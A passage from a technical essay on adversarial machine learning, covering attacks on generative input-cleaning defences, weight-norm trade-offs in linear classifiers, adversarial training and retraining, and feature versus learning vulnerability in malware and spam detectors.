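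Two of the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked use a generative model to clean the input before passing it to an ordinary classifier. PixelDefend searches near the input for a more probable image. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, which the new attack cut to 9%. Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image that a generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images of digits, which Defense-GAN would leave unchanged if it always found the closest image. In practice it did not, and its errors disrupted the attack, which succeeded only 45% of the time. Still, the existence of adversarial examples that the generator can produce counts against the idea that such examples are always improbable combinations of pixels.

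### Keeping the linear model and moving its weights

The opposite approach keeps the weighted sum and changes the weights, as the evenly weighted malware detectors did. How much this helps depends on what changes the attacker can make. Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 features and a weight vector with an L2 norm of 1. One attacker can change every feature by 0.01, while another can change a single feature by 1.

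| Weights | L1 norm | L-infinity norm | Shift from changing every feature by 0.01 | Shift from changing one feature by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 weights of 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 weights of 0.1, the rest zero | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One weight of 1, the rest zero | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

No choice of weights does well in both columns. Each squared weight is at most the largest absolute weight times its own absolute value, so adding them up gives

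‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖∞ × ‖w‖₁

When the L2 norm is 1, the product of the two norms on the right is at least 1, and the product of the two shifts is at least 0.01. So if one shift is below 0.1, the other must be above 0.1.

The table holds the length of the weight vector fixed, but the size of the change an input can withstand is its score divided by the dual norm of the weights, and the score depends on the data. If all the features were equally informative, even weights would be at least as good against both attackers. When a few features are strong and many are weak, the better choice of weights depends on which attacker the defender faces. The model of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, has one strong feature and 10,000 faint ones. Relying on the strong feature is much safer there if the attacker can change every feature slightly. But an attacker who can concentrate the change needs a total change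 of only 1 to defeat a classifier that relies on the strong feature, compared with about 300 for one that relies on the faint features.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training doesn't require giving up either assumption, so its results indicate how much of the vulnerability comes from the way people train models. For logistic regression it has an exact form. With labels y of +1 and −1, ordinary training minimises the average of

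log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

Training against an L-infinity attacker subtracts the largest possible shift, ε‖w‖₁, from the correct-side score y(w·x + b), and so minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

(The version printed in the 2014 paper has the wrong sign for examples with y = −1.) The ε‖w‖₁ term resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the term is inside the loss, so its effect fades once an example is classified correctly by a wide margin. If ε‖w‖₁ is 2 and the correct-side score is 5, the attack raises the loss from 0.007 to 0.049. At a score of 10, the loss under attack is only 0.0003, so the example puts almost no pressure on the weights. An ordinary L1 penalty keeps pushing the weights toward zero however high the score is. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer of a maxout network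 left it with more than 5% error on its training digits, although adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

A drawback of this difference is that the term doesn't fade on examples that are hard for the classifier, so adversarial training worsens the fit of a model that already fits poorly.

Training the maxout network on an equal mix of clean digits and FGSM examples, recomputed as the network changed, reduced its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly lowered its error on unaltered digits. Two networks trained with random noise of the same size instead still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under FGSM, because random changes mostly cancel and so rarely give the network a difficult example.

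The 17.9% error rate looks less impressive in light of later work. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an example, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Its error rate was slightly higher, at 19.6%, on adversarial examples made for the original network than on those made for itself. Athalye and colleagues later listed this pattern as a warning sign. The gap is small, but it fits the later finding that multi-step attacks defeat networks trained only on FGSM examples.

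*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) presents a method that works with any learning algorithm. It trains a classifier, finds the best evasion for each malicious training example, adds these altered examples to the data, and trains again. It stops when the attacker has no new evasions left, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in the paper's experiments. If the search for evasions is exact, the final training loss can't be lower than the lowest loss that any classifier of that kind could achieve under attack, because the final training set contains the attacker's best evasions against the final classifier. In practice the search is often approximate, which weakens the guarantee.

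Li and colleagues applied retraining to naive Bayes, logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks, using company emails and, for most of the models, MNIST digits. It made every type of classifier much harder to evade, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. A spam filter can therefore keep both assumptions and still become much more secure against a known kind of attacker, as Dalvi and colleagues had found with their adapted filter. However, the same procedure generated the attacks used in training and testing, and retraining should look best under that condition.

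Among classifiers that had not been retrained, neural networks with three hidden layers were harder to evade than logistic regression or linear support vector machines when the features were word frequencies. When the features recorded only whether each word was present, these networks were easier to evade than the linear models, including naive Bayes. So linear models are not always easier to evade, and neither are models that assume independence.

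Adversarial training has improved more slowly on photographs since Athalye and colleagues measured the 47% in 2018. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now scores networks with AutoAttack. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 networks from it, including a 2023 entry with a robust accuracy of 71.07% at 8/255. An ordinary network in the same comparison had 94.78% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one. Salvatore and colleagues say that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

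Adversarial training affects not only a network's linearity but also how many features it stores and how sensitive it is to each of them, so the rise from 0% to 71% can't be credited to any one explanation. It also protects mainly against the attacker it was designed for. Athalye and colleagues note that training on L-infinity attacks gives only limited protection under other norms, as we would expect from the trade-off between weightings.

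### Weak learning and weak features

Maiorca and colleagues retrained the Flash malware detector with 3,000 attacked files added to each training set, but the new classifiers were almost as easy to evade as the old ones. They explain this by distinguishing two reasons why an attack can succeed.

An altered file may end up in a region of the feature space that contains no training data and that the classifier happens to label harmless. Retraining can correct this, as can a classifier that treats everything far from known harmless files as suspicious. Alternatively, the altered file may have the same feature values as harmless files. If a detector receives 100 harmless files and 100 malicious ones with identical features, it must give all 200 the same answer, and 100 of those answers will be wrong. This is true whether or not the detector is linear, assumes independence, or has been retrained.

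Maiorca and colleagues put this into a formula. Let f be the best possible classifier for ordinary data, and f′ the best possible classifier for the attacked data. The rise in f's error rate is then the sum of two parts:

- feature vulnerability, which is the error of f′ on attacked data minus the error of f on ordinary data
- learning vulnerability, which is the error of f on attacked data minus the error of f′ on the same data

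In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, naive Bayes is the best classifier, with an error rate of 0.05% on ordinary data. An attacker shifts each of the 10,000 weakly predictive features toward the wrong class, and the defender then retrains.

| Shift of each faint feature | Error before retraining | Lowest error after retraining | Learning vulnerability | Feature vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
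| 0.03 | 33% | 5% | 28 points | 5 points |
| 0.06 | 99.4% | 0.05% | 99 points | 0 |

The larger shift does more damage at first but is easier to repair, because it reverses the faint features and a retrained classifier can use them with the opposite sign. The smaller shift erases the evidence in the faint features, leaving only the strong feature, which is wrong 5% of the time. The formula assumes a fixed attack, but a real attacker would notice the retraining and switch to the smaller shift, so 5% is a better estimate of the error rate the defender can achieve.

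In the Flash experiment, the attacked files did move towards the harmless ones. Maiorca and colleagues estimated how much the overlap between the two groups raised an upper bound on the lowest possible error. After 100 additions, the bound had risen by 0.076 for attacks on the original classifier and 0.131 for attacks on the retrained one. They infer that retraining forced the attacker to imitate harmless files more closely, and that the features are too weak. None of the 50 features was both much more common in malware than in harmless files and impossible to remove or disguise.

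The measurements support only part of this. A rise of 13 percentage points in an upper bound falls well short of making the two groups indistinguishable, and the estimate assumes that both groups follow bell curves with the same spread in every direction. Maiorca and colleagues also describe adding attacked files to the training data only once, with fixed numbers of changes, whereas Li and colleagues kept attacking and retraining until the attacker found no new evasions. Some of the remaining weakness may therefore have come from the learning. The retraining did raise the RBF machine's accuracy from 69.5% to 85.1% on malware first seen in 2016, which the classifiers had not been trained on.

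People can usually still recognise a photograph after a change of 8/255 per pixel, so the altered pixels must contain enough evidence for the right answer. Feature vulnerability at that budget is therefore probably small, and better learning should in principle be able to correct most of the weaknesses that attackers exploit in image classifiers. Malware detectors lack this human check, as does a spam filter that sees only a list of words, because a person given the same list might also be fooled.
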